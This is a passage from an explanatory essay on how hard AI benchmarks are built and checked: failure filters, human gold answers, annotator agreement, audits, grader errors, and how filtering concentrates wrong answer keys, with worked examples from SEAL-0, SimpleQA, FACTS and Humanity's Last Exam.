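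Payment by accepted question also affects which subjects the benchmark covers, because a writer who finds an area where the models fail can earn more by writing more questions in it. One contributor to *Humanity's Last Exam*, hynwprk, reports a $500 prize and 14 accepted questions, many of them from computational game theory. By contrast, cesaregardito moved on because he thought a benchmark covering all of mathematics would have room for only one or two questions from his field.

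### SEAL-0: revise until everything fails

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) went further in *SealQA*, a set of factual questions for which a web search turns up conflicting or useless pages. The writers were supposed to keep refining each question until several models failed it repeatedly. Six researchers in natural language processing spent eight months building the set. A question took about 45 minutes to draft and, on average, more than an hour with review and revision.

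The hardest subset, SEAL-0, is named for the 0% accuracy its builders wanted. They tested each question on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both, and Llama 4 Scout, with and without web browsing. They kept a question only if every model failed across 10 to 15 attempts. This could mean 10 to 15 attempts per model or in total. If it means in total, each model may have had only one try with browsing and one without, since five models in two conditions already make ten attempts.

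Pham and colleagues cite SimpleQA as a precedent for selecting questions that models fail. SimpleQA required at least one wrong answer in four, while their benchmark, SEAL-0, required every answer to be wrong.

The builders also published SEAL-HARD, a larger set of 254 questions that includes the 111 in SEAL-0 and 143 others that were difficult but didn't meet the strict rule. GPT-4.1 with browsing scores 20.5% on SEAL-HARD, or about 52 questions. It scores zero on SEAL-0, so all 52 must be among the other 143, which gives 36% on those. The same people wrote both groups of questions for the same purpose, so much of the drop from 36% to zero comes from sorting the questions by whether models such as GPT-4.1 had already failed them.

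Strict filtering also leaves fewer items, which makes scores less precise. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which Pham and colleagues tested after SealQA's release, scored 43.2% and 41.4% on SEAL-0, a difference of two questions out of 111. The 95% margin of error on GPT-5's score is about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for GPT-4o on the much larger SimpleQA. Pham and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning brings no reliable gains on SEAL-0. OpenAI's o3 answered 13 questions correctly at low reasoning effort, 19 at medium and 16 at high, but these numbers are too small to show whether more reasoning helps or hurts.

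The questions that remain after so much selection may also be odd. Five researchers who hadn't written any of the questions tried 50 from SEAL-HARD, with unlimited use of Google and 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8%, and the best of them reached 64%. Pham and colleagues then gave them five web pages per question, one of which contained the correct answer, and the average rose only to 50.4%. The misleading pages may have been very convincing, or informed people might dispute some of the gold answers. A failure filter can't distinguish between these two explanations, because it counts every mismatch with the gold answer as a sign of difficulty.

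### Setting an upper limit

Some builders also filter out items that are too hard. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) describes this for training data. A small model, Qwen3-8B, tried each problem four times without extended reasoning, and the builders kept only the problems it failed every time, about 815,300. A stronger reasoning model then tried each of these five times, and the builders dropped those it couldn't solve as too difficult or ambiguous. About 459,600 remained, so the stronger model failed 44% of the problems that the small model had failed.

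Some of those were presumably sound but very hard. Losing them hardly matters for training data, as there are plenty of others. A benchmark for the strongest models can't use this method, because its builders have no stronger model to call on and want to exclude any item that a current frontier model solves. They have to rely on people to tell a hard item from a broken one.

A benchmark can use both limits if they apply to different conditions. Each question in *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) presents two candidates for how to continue from some point in a long task. Four models first see only the two candidates, and the builders remove the question if all four choose correctly. Then the models see the full record of the task, and the builders keep the question only if all four choose correctly. The information in the record must therefore be what makes the question answerable. But because these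 four models have all passed every released question at least once with the full record, their scores in that condition will be inflated.

### Keeping the tested models out of the filter

A test is harder for the models used to filter its questions than for their competitors. Google's FACTS Parametric, a set of factual questions that models have to answer from memory, avoids this by filtering with models that aren't being tested. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, started with questions that reflect what many users ask about and picked those on less popular topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied a provisional answer to each, and the builders kept the questions whose answers Wikipedia supported. Five open-weight models then tried these questions without search, and the builders kept only those that none of the five got right. The leaderboard ranks proprietary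 models, none of which took part in this last step.

The scores are spread out, as a benchmark's should be. Gemini 3 Pro answers 76.4% of the 2,104 questions, GPT-5 55.8% and Grok 4 Fast 15.8%. These figures are much higher than those on SEAL-0, although both filters kept only questions that every reference model failed. The main reason is probably that the strongest proprietary models could supply many facts that the open-weight ones couldn't.

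The separation is not complete, however. During filtering, an answer counted as correct if it matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and that model is also on the leaderboard, ranking second on this test with 63.2%. Three human annotators later checked each question and could correct the answer, which should remove most of Gemini's mistakes. But the questions still come from the set for which Gemini found an answer supported by Wikipedia. This could favour Gemini models or have a negligible effect, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

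Correcting answers after filtering can also leave easy questions in a benchmark meant for hard ones. Suppose Gemini's provisional answer is wrong and all five open-weight models give the right one. The filter counts five failures and keeps the question. An annotator may later correct the answer, but the question stays in the benchmark. Running the filter again after the corrections would catch it.

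FACTS Search tests models that can use a search engine. Cheng and colleagues filtered its questions with their own company's models, and as a last step they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. The same model scores 60.0% with search, which suggests that search makes many of these questions answerable. For part of the benchmark, they also removed questions that Gemini could answer with search, so those items are harder for Gemini under the test's conditions.

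Using an outside model as the filter has its own limits, as the legal items from *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* show. The builders wanted items that could not be answered from the options alone, so they filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items, also with the question hidden. The filter had removed the clues that Haiku could use but left many that GPT-5.6 could use.

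### Why the kept share matters

The kept share determines how a low score on the finished benchmark relates to the original pool. Let k be the kept share, f a model's pass rate on the kept items and d its pass rate on the discarded ones. Its pass rate on the whole pool is

pool pass rate = k·f + (1 − k)·d

Suppose a model passes 10% of the kept items and 95% of the discarded ones. If the filter kept 10% of the pool, the model's pass rate on the whole pool is 86.5%. If the filter kept 80%, that pass rate is 27%. The benchmark score is 10% in both cases because it covers only the kept items.

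For a reference model, d, the pass rate on the discarded items, is usually close to 100% under a strict single-attempt filter, but it can be much lower under other rules. Finding d for a held-out model requires running that model on the discarded items. The share of items kept is therefore not enough to calculate a model's pass rate on the unfiltered pool, but even a rough estimate requires it.

*The Tasteful Agent* reports the counts for every stage. The builders extracted 4,657 candidates from records of agents' work, and the generator model rejected most of them for lack of clean evidence, which left 1,809. The failure filter, which removes questions that are too easy, reduced these to 729, and the check against the full record left 502. The failure filter therefore kept 40% of the items it received (729 of 1,809). The share that survived every stage is 11% (502 of 4,657), but using that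 figure would make the filter look far more severe than it was, because it includes the items lost at other stages.

Phan and colleagues counted attempts when they filtered questions for Humanity's Last Exam, so the share of questions that passed the model filter is uncertain. They logged over 70,000 attempts, from which about 13,000 questions went on to human review. Reviewers reduced these to 6,000 candidates, and the final public exam has 2,500 questions, with others held back in a private set. The Decoder reported in *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"* that the researchers had started with 70,000 questions, which would mean the filter kept 19% of them. But a contributor who tried three versions of a question may have added three to the count. If contributors averaged three attempts per question, there were about 23,000 distinct questions and the filter kept 56%. cesaregardito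 could find no record of his own unsuccessful questions, so contributors can't easily supply the number of distinct questions.

| Benchmark | What the failure filter required | Published counts | Kept share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | At least one of four answers wrong | 4,326 final questions | Not given |
| Humanity's Last Exam | All models wrong, or all but one on multiple choice | Over 70,000 attempts; about 13,000 submissions; 6,000 candidates; 2,500 public questions | Unclear, because the count starts with attempts |
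| SEAL-0 | Five models wrong on every attempt | 111 final questions; 143 others that missed the strict rule | Not given |
| FACTS Parametric | Five open-weight models all wrong | 2,104 final questions | Not given |
| *The Tasteful Agent* | At least one of four models wrong without the task record | 4,657; 1,809; 729; 502 | 40% |

For FACTS Parametric, the missing number would be easy to supply because the builders ran a fixed set of questions through the filter once. It would also be unusually valuable because the pool reflects what people really ask. The pool is harder to define for SealQA and SimpleQA. Pham and colleagues report dropping many early ideas because the models could handle them, and a writer who drops an idea after ten minutes may never write it up as a question.

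When writers can revise, the builders could publish the share of first drafts that were accepted and the number of revisions each accepted item took. Even first drafts change as writers learn which questions the models fail. cesaregardito started with ordinary group theory, but by the time his questions were accepted, he was basing them on obscure theorems from his doctoral field. The drafts from each writer's first day would probably give the fairest estimate of how often the models failed before writers learned their weaknesses.

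## Collecting and checking human gold answers

The answers in a candidate pool are usually provisional, and in many pipelines a model wrote them. Benchmark builders have people work out the answers, or at least check them, to keep the model's mistakes out of the answer key.

Model-written answers can also look better supported than they are. OpenBioRQ has no official answer key, but each question comes with a model-written "gold" answer, which Jeong used only as background for the grading checklists. These answers cite papers by their identifiers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. In an audit of about 360 citations, nearly every identifier led to a real paper, but a judge model rated about 74% of the papers as not supporting the claims they were cited for. On a smaller sample, the share was 73.5% with the same judge and 72.8% with a judge from a different model family.

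Both judges read only titles and abstracts, and no biomedical expert has confirmed their verdicts. When a non-expert checked other citations from the same project, they flagged fewer wrong papers than the models had, so the real share may be lower than 74%. An answer can also be right when its citation is wrong. In one of Jeong's examples, a model gave a roughly correct figure for the efficacy of a Covid vaccine but cited an ophthalmology study. Still, a reviewer who checked only that the links worked would have approved almost all of these answers.

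A "verified" label in a dataset doesn't always mean that someone checked the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) introduces 784 factual questions, 384 of them marked "verified". Kazei explains that this label reflects only where the answer came from, and that nobody checked those answers independently.

### A protocol for human answers

Annotators should be able to answer the questions themselves. *LabCompiler* (2026), which tests whether models can find and repair mistakes in laboratory protocols, recruited five reviewers with doctorates and about three to five years of laboratory experience. The invented date test needs only careful people who know where to find official lists of public holidays.

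At least two annotators should answer each item without seeing the provisional answer, the reference model's answer or each other's. It also helps not to tell them that a model failed these items, since they might then assume that whatever a model would say is wrong. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a set of Indonesian questions on clinical nutrition, three nutritionists wrote the reference answers, but each worked on different reports, so every item has only one answer. If the answers for one group of reports are unusual, nobody can tell whether the reports or the nutritionist made them so.

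Annotators should record the evidence for each answer, such as a page, a quotation or a calculation. For the library question, that would be the count of 21 days and the official list of bank holidays in England. An adjudicator can then see quickly why two answers differ, and an auditor can see whether two matching answers came from the same website.

The form should also let annotators mark a question as ambiguous. Without this option, an annotator who gets the library question with "in Leeds" missing has to assume a country. Two English annotators would probably both assume England and agree on 27 December, and nobody would notice the flaw. The form should require an explicit verdict, too. In an audit of *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, some reviewers returned an answer without comment, and the builders counted this as a vote to keep the item.

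When the answers differ, another qualified person should review both along with the evidence. A majority vote is not enough because it can correct an annotator's mistake but can't clarify an ambiguous question. *VERISCORE* (2024) describes nine disagreements among people who were checking claims against search results. Some came from mistakes, such as misreading a name. Others came from different interpretations of the wording, for example when the claim said "can" and the evidence said "could". The rest involved long, complicated claims or evidence that supported the claim only indirectly.

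*TWIST* (2026) is a benchmark on how assistants use what they remember from conversations. Two people separately labelled all 200 candidate items without seeing the answer key. Of the 61 items that went to adjudication, they dropped 39 and kept 22. One annotator was the benchmark's author, who also led the adjudication, and earlier votes on each item were visible during the discussion. *TWIST* discloses all this, but an outside adjudicator who decided before seeing the votes would have been a stronger check.

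Finally, people who had no part in building the benchmark should answer a random sample of the finished items. *HEART-Bench* (2026), which asks what a given character would most likely do in a situation, comes close to this. Three outside experts answered 176 items, spread evenly over characters and stages of life, without seeing the key. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 items, and two of them did on the other 19. A fourth expert reviewed those 19 and approved every one, but this expert knew the keyed answers, which may have made them easier to accept. The share of doubtful items in the sample ranges from 0% to 11%, depending on how much weight one gives the lone dissenters.

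### When annotators see the model's answer

Reviewing an existing answer seems to take less work than producing a new one. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this affects the answers in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers read 200 quotations from community discussions in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as choices already highlighted.

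The unaided workers' labels had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's. For workers who saw suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%, depending on the format. These workers were also more confident in their work but no faster, though they had to answer an extra question about the quality of the suggestions.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4's labels against both sets of human labels. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided workers and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. Its own labels were the same in both cases, so the whole gain came from the change in the human labels. Llama 3.1 70B gained about as much when workers saw its suggestions.

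The suggestions also made the human labels look more reliable. The five workers unanimously endorsed 8% of GPT-4's labels when working unaided and 38% when the labels were highlighted for them. A benchmark builder who looked only at agreement would conclude that the highlighting had improved the annotation.

These were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and experts may resist suggestions better when a question has a single provable answer. But if a hard benchmark question takes an hour to solve and the suggested answer looks plausible, many experts will be tempted to check a few steps and approve it.

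Annotators can still benefit from a model's help if they see its output only after recording their own judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order when it asked annotators to infer facts about a speaker from a sentence. The output sometimes included inferences they had missed, such as that someone who says "This doesn't look vegetarian!" may well be a vegetarian. Keeping both the original and the revised judgement also shows how often the model's output changed people's minds.

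### Paying people for a model's failures

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers wrote five questions about a short Wikipedia passage and highlighted the answers. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage. Some workers, chosen at random, also got $0.15 for each question that a model answered incorrectly, which doubled their pay if it answered all five incorrectly. The software counted the model as wrong if its answer overlapped too little with the words the worker had highlighted. A worker could earn the bonus by writing a hard question, but also by writing an unclear one or highlighting the wrong words.

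The bonus and the feedback from the model changed what people wrote. Of 100 sampled questions by workers trying to fool BERT, 18 involved numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of 100 by workers who had no model to fool. Workers trying to fool another model, ELECTRA, showed no such difference, so the effect seems to depend on which questions the model tends to get wrong. A few workers ignored the instructions and wrote puzzles about the numbers in the passage. Other workers, acting as validators, caught most but not all of these puzzles.

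The validators checked about 20% of the questions. If at least a fifth of a writer's checked questions were faulty, Kaushik and colleagues threw out everything by that writer. This rule removes careless writers but not every faulty question. A writer with a fault rate of 15% would probably pass, and most of their faulty questions would stay in the dataset unchecked.

For Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues paid writers a bonus for fooling the model only if other people confirmed that the model was wrong. A writer who submits a wrong gold answer then earns no bonus, as long as the checkers notice the error. The checkers should earn the same whether they approve or reject an item.

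Humanity's Last Exam also required human approval before contributors could win a prize or become co-authors. In the first of two rounds, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees graded each submission against a rubric and suggested improvements. In the second round, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions. Phan and colleagues report that each submission included the contributor's answer and a detailed solution, so reviewers judged someone else's answer instead of working out their own. Later audits found many errors in the answer key.

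### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. It can mislead when there are few possible answers and one is much more common than the others. Suppose two people check 100 proposed answers from the date test, and each marks 90 as correct and 10 as wrong. Both say "correct" on 85 and both say "wrong" on 5, so they agree on 90%. But if each had chosen at random which 90 to mark correct, they would have agreed on 82% on average, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

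Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If each person had marked half of the answers as correct and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

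Kappa is most useful for verdicts such as "correct" and "wrong". When annotators supply a date or a name, they are very unlikely to agree by chance, so kappa and raw agreement are nearly the same.

Percentage agreement and kappa don't show which way the disagreements go. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), the author and a panel of models each labelled 500 translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, as valid or as having a minor or major error. They agreed on 72.4%, with a kappa of 0.559. The panel caught 97.4% of the translations the author considered faulty, but the author considered more than a third of those it flagged to be valid. The panel is therefore useful for a first screening but not reliable enough to make the final decision.

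Agreement also rises if builders measure it after removing the disputed items. In *TWIST*, the agreement score was 0.565 on the candidates and 0.851 on the items that survived adjudication. Only the lower score measures how reliably the two people labelled the material. The higher score is largely a result of removing the disagreements, and the builders say it is not an independent estimate of the final key's reliability.

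A builder with three or more annotators can give more weight to the reliable ones. The Dawid-Skene model, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, does this without an answer key. It can start from the majority verdict on each item and estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of error. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each verdict, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

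Suppose the model estimates that Anna is right 95% of the time, and Ben and Carla 60% each. Anna says that a proposed answer is correct, while Ben and Carla say it is wrong. If both verdicts were equally likely beforehand, the comparison is

correct: 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.152

wrong: 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.018

The probability that the answer is correct is 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or 89%. A majority vote would have marked it incorrect. Estimating these error rates requires many items with overlapping annotators, so the model couldn't be used on the reference answers in *IndoNutriQA*, which each have a single author. The model also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently.

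### When annotators share a source

That assumption often fails. If two people check the library question on the same website, and the site has left out Boxing Day, both will answer 26 December. If they look up every answer on a site that is wrong about 5% of the questions, they will agree on every question, kappa will be 1, and 5% of the gold answers will be wrong. The Dawid-Skene model would make things worse, because it would rate both people as highly reliable based on their agreement.

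*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.88 between two people who rated models' answers to legal questions. The builders considered specialised legal expertise unnecessary because both raters had the official answer and the relevant legal documents. The kappa shows that the raters applied the official answer consistently, but it doesn't measure whether that answer was right.

Models can share mistakes too, since they learn from much of the same text. Jeong's two judge models agreed with each other (kappa 0.755) much more than with the non-expert (0.29 and 0.51) on whether papers supported the claims that cited them. Schroeder and colleagues similarly found that Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (F1 0.62) better than they matched the unaided workers' (F1 0.44). In some of these cases, the models may have been right more often than the people. But a second model's agreement is still weaker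 evidence than it looks, so builders shouldn't count that model as a second independent annotator.

Requiring annotators to use different sources helps if the sources are independent. Two news sites may have copied a date from the same press release.

### Auditing a random sample

To estimate the gold error rate, a builder can draw items at random from the finished benchmark and have qualified people examine them closely. If a share p of n audited items turns out to be faulty, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

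p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If 54 of 300 items are faulty, p is 18% and the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the gold error rate is probably between about 14% and 22%. With 100 items the margin would be 7.5 points, and with 1,200 it would be 2.2.

The formula doesn't work when the auditors find no faults, since it would give a margin of zero. A common substitute is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the fault rate at about 3/n, where n is the number of items checked. Kazei uses it for a check in which two graders agreed on all 30 answers, so they could still disagree on up to about 10% of answers in general.

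The formula also assumes that every audited item is a separate draw. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital records, an emergency physician judged 44% of the reference answers fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong. These percentages come from 241 records but only 120 questions, because the physician scored each question once for each of two systems, with one repeat. If the questions were a random sample, the margin of error on the 29.5% would be about 8 points, not the 6 that 241 separate questions would give. The answers clearly needed work, but the exact figure is much less certain, also because only one physician took part and we can't tell how often a colleague would have disagreed.

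An audit of suspicious items doesn't give a benchmark's overall error rate. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) automatically flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer, but not the one in the key. An automatic verifier then checked about 1,000 of the flagged questions and found the key wrong in 23.8%. In a benchmark of 10,000 questions, that would mean at least 2.4% of the gold answers were wrong, but the 9,000 unchecked questions could contain any number of further errors. Screening of this kind is a good way to find mistakes to fix, but estimating how many there are requires a random sample.

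An audit's result also depends on who does it. Three raters audited the answers in *IndoNutriQA* and found about one in ten incorrect or contestable. Two of them had written reference answers for the benchmark, so they may have been inclined to approve work like their own. The confidence interval doesn't account for any such bias.

### How SimpleQA's answers were checked

SimpleQA used many of these steps. OpenAI's annotators, whom Wei and colleagues call AI trainers, wrote the questions. ChatGPT then screened them for problems such as missing units or several possible answers, and the trainers revised the faulty ones. A second trainer answered each question independently and judged whether it had a single indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same over time.

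Wei and colleagues dropped a question if the two trainers' answers differed or the second trainer objected to the question. They also required the trainers' sources to include at least two different websites. This only partly guarded against shared sources, because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and the other website may have taken its facts from Wikipedia.

As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 questions chosen at random. The automatic grader marked 94.4% of the answers as correct, which left 56 apparent errors. Wei and colleagues examined all of them:

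| Cause of the mismatch | Questions |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 15 |
| The third trainer's answer was incomplete | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted their own source | 6 |
| The question or gold answer had a real fault | 28 |

Half of the mismatches, or 2.8% of the sample, were therefore faults in the benchmark. One faulty question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, but reputable websites gave different dates. A third asked about an exhibition of John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car had been exhibited in both 2014 and 2015.

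Wei and colleagues estimate an error rate of around 3%. The sampling error is about one percentage point, so the same kinds of fault probably affect between 80 and 160 of the 4,326 questions. But they examined only questions where the third trainer's answer didn't match. If all three trainers had relied on the same incorrect Wikipedia article, the question would be among the 944 that counted as correct. The 2.8% is therefore best read as the rate of faults that a third person's disagreement can reveal. Haas and colleagues later found more labels to correct.

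The results also roughly indicate the highest score to expect from a careful person. The third trainer scored 94.4%, and that trainer's own mistakes accounted for only 1.3 points of the shortfall.

### Questions with several defensible answers

Some disagreements remain after everyone has read the evidence carefully. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), the task was to decide whether a document supported a statement. One document mentioned "United", and the statement referred to the "Red Devils". A reader who knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United may consider the statement supported, while a reader who relies only on the document may not. Both readings are reasonable unless the instructions say whether outside knowledge is allowed.

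Seo and colleagues started with 1,749 such items from 14 benchmarks. They picked out 344 on which at least one of four models gave an answer that differed from the official label, with reasons that three judge models rated as convincing. Two people then examined each of these for about four minutes on average. At first they agreed on only 52.4%, so the researchers went back over many of the disagreements to correct simple mistakes. They finally classed 117 items as mislabelled (6.7% of the original set) and 159 as ambiguous (9.1%). The most common cause of ambiguity was missing or indirect information in the document, followed by vague wording.

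Both percentages are probably too low, because nobody examined the other 1,405 items. But the reviewers read a model's reasoning before they could form their own view, which may have led them to judge the label wrong too often.

MiniCheck, a small specialised model, ranked second of nine on the original items but fifth after the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items.

A builder who finds an ambiguous question can rewrite it, remove it or accept more than one answer. For example, the question about Lennon's car could ask for both years. In *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic scholarship, experts reviewed 462 questions and corrected 112. Many corrections changed which answers the benchmark accepts or how many items a complete answer must list. *LabCompiler* treats the expert's repair of a laboratory protocol as one valid solution and grades other repairs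 by their meaning.

Removing every disputed question makes the answer key more reliable but narrows what the benchmark tests. Two good doctors may recommend different treatments for the same patient, and a medical benchmark without such cases would leave out an important part of a doctor's work. For these questions, publishing the spread of expert answers makes more sense than forcing a single one. A failure filter shouldn't count a model as wrong for giving an answer that some of the experts gave.

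### Errors by the automatic grader

Even with a perfect key, a grader has to decide whether "two days after Christmas" matches "27 December". The grader is usually another model, which is given the gold answer and the response. Its grading can only be as good as the key. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that graders inherit any gaps in the reference answers and, without a reference, tend to accept too many wrong answers.

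Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses to SimpleQA and disagreed with the grader on only two. Such close agreement fits a benchmark whose answers are short names and dates, although the same grader rejected 15 correct answers among the third trainer's 1,000. Haas and colleagues looked for weak points by having the grader mark each response ten times, at a setting that makes its verdicts vary more. They then revised its instructions to deal with the kinds of response that received inconsistent verdicts. This method finds inconsistent grading, but it would miss an error that the grader makes every time.

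A grader that only checks whether the reference answer appears somewhere in the response can be too lenient. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) describes five responses to one question about a user's past conversations. In each, the model said it had found nothing relevant, then offered general advice that happened to contain the reference answer. The automatic grader accepted all five. On a random sample of responses, it agreed with one human grader 92.9% of the time. When the researchers added cases they had picked for closer inspection, agreement fell to 86.6%. Agreement measured on easy responses may therefore overstate agreement on hard ones.

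The grader in *Beyond Case Law* was too strict. It compared GPT-4o's answers with the key, and people graded the same answers:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader and the people agreed on 88.3% of the answers (a kappa of 0.74), but GPT-4o scored 62.1% according to the grader and 72.0% according to the people. Many of the rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the answer key.

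The same grader could inflate the score on a harder benchmark. It rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct (10.8 out of 72.0) and accepted 3.2% of those they considered incorrect (0.9 out of 28.0). If these rates stayed the same on a test where a model gets 5% of the items right, the grader would accept correct answers on 4.25% of the items and wrong answers on about 3%, for a score of 7.3%. Over 40% of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

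## Why the failure filter concentrates wrong gold answers

If an item's gold answer is wrong, the reference model's answer will nearly always differ from it, even when the model is right. The failure filter therefore removes most of the items with correct gold answers but almost none of those with wrong ones, so a small gold error rate in the candidate pool becomes a much larger one among the remaining items.

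### How 3% becomes 23%

If 30 items in a pool of 1,000 (3%) have wrong gold answers, and the reference model answers 90% of the other 970 correctly, it fails 97 sound items. It also fails about 29 of the 30 faulty ones (98%), because it rarely gives the same wrong answer as the key. The filter therefore keeps 126 items, of which 23% are faulty.

Bayes' rule gives the result for any set of rates. Let g be the gold error rate in the pool, a the model's accuracy on sound items, and b the share of faulty items that it fails. The gold error rate after filtering, e, is

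e = g·b / [ g·b + (1 − g)(1 − a) ]

The number of faulty items has barely changed. Their share has grown because 873 sound items have gone.

A stronger reference model increases the share of faulty items. If it answers 97% of the sound items correctly, the filter keeps only 29 sound items along with the 29 faulty ones, so half of the kept items are faulty. Switching to a stronger model to get harder items from the same pool therefore also makes the answer key less reliable.

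The invented date test had the same problem. The two annotators dropped 20 of the 100 questions that survived the filter, but those 20 made up only 2% of the original 1,000.

The share of faulty items also depends on how strict the filter is. If a second model also has to fail, and it fails half of the sound items that the first one failed, about 49 sound items and 29 faulty ones remain, so 37% are faulty. That share would be 75% if the two models' mistakes on sound items were independent. A lenient filter leaves a much smaller share. If a model gets four independent attempts at each item and one wrong answer is enough to keep it, about 334 sound items remain and only 8% of the kept items are faulty.

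This may partly explain why Wei and colleagues estimated an error rate of only about 3% for SimpleQA, which used a lenient filter, while audits of Humanity's Last Exam, which used a strict one, found far higher rates. But the subjects also differ, and it is easier to check who won an award than to check a result in algebraic geometry.

Some faults pass the filter more often than others. If a question has two defensible answers and the model picks the gold one half the time, the filter removes half of such questions. If the pool contained 30 of these questions instead of 30 with wrong gold answers, the faulty share after filtering would be 13%. Ambiguous questions still become more common after filtering, and Phang and colleagues found that items on which annotators disagreed were overrepresented in their filtered datasets.

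People who check the kept items can undo much of this concentration, but the same check leaves a larger share of faulty items when the filter has removed more. Suppose they catch 80% of the faulty items and reject no sound ones. With the 90% model, six of the 103 remaining items are faulty, or 6%. With the 97% model, six of 35 are faulty, or 17%.

### Correcting a score for faulty items

If a builder knows the gold error rate e, it is possible to estimate how a model would have scored on the sound items alone. The observed score is

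observed score = (1 − e) × true score + e × m

where the true score is the pass rate on sound items and m is the chance of matching a wrong gold answer. Solving for the true score gives

true score = (observed score − e × m) / (1 − e)

With e at 20%, an observed score of 30% and m at 2%, the true score is (0.30 − 0.004) / 0.80, or 37%.

Usually e comes from an audit with a margin of error. If e is between 15% and 25%, the true score in this example is between 35% and 39%.

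The correction is small for low scores. With the same 20% of faulty items, an observed 5% becomes 5.75%, and the 10% pass rate in the earlier example becomes 12%. A model that should score 90% would still score about 72%. Faulty items can therefore hide how good a strong model is, but they can't explain a score close to zero unless most of the answer key is wrong.

Wrong gold answers matter more near the top of the score range. A perfect model would score 80.4% on this benchmark, and it would get the last 0.4 points by matching wrong gold answers. Above that level, a higher score means a model has reproduced more of the mistakes in the answer key.

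The formula doesn't predict the effect of repairing the faulty items and keeping them. In the pool of 1,000, the reference model failed 97 sound items because it couldn't answer them. It failed the other 29 because their gold answers were wrong, and it would probably pass about 26 of them with correct ones. Repairing the faulty items in a filtered benchmark should therefore raise scores more than removing them would.

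### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam combined a strict filter with a light check of the answers. Its reviewers did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if this would take more than five minutes. After publication, the organisers invited the public to report errors and paid for useful reports.

FutureHouse builds AI agents that search the scientific literature. In July 2025, it used its agent Crow and independent experts to check the benchmark's answers to 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, as Ríos (2025) describes in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*. Published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points) and supported about half. The remaining fifth depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence.

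One disputed question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only five atoms of it, theory predicts that it would be a solid, and published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that answers radon is marked wrong, and the failure filter treats this as evidence that the question is difficult.

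Another question is how long one may use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the American pharmacy standard as allowing an hour for vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately. Anyone who relies on a training slide that blurs this distinction will get the official answer.

A conflict with the literature doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, since the literature can be wrong or out of date. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* uses the broader description "wrong or misleading", which fits the oganesson question better. FutureHouse published a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that passed its checks.

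The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that experts in that review disputed about 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%, if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

They give several reasons for preferring the lower figure. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. Some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which a literature search may not find. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, but outside reviewers looked for a source that proved one.

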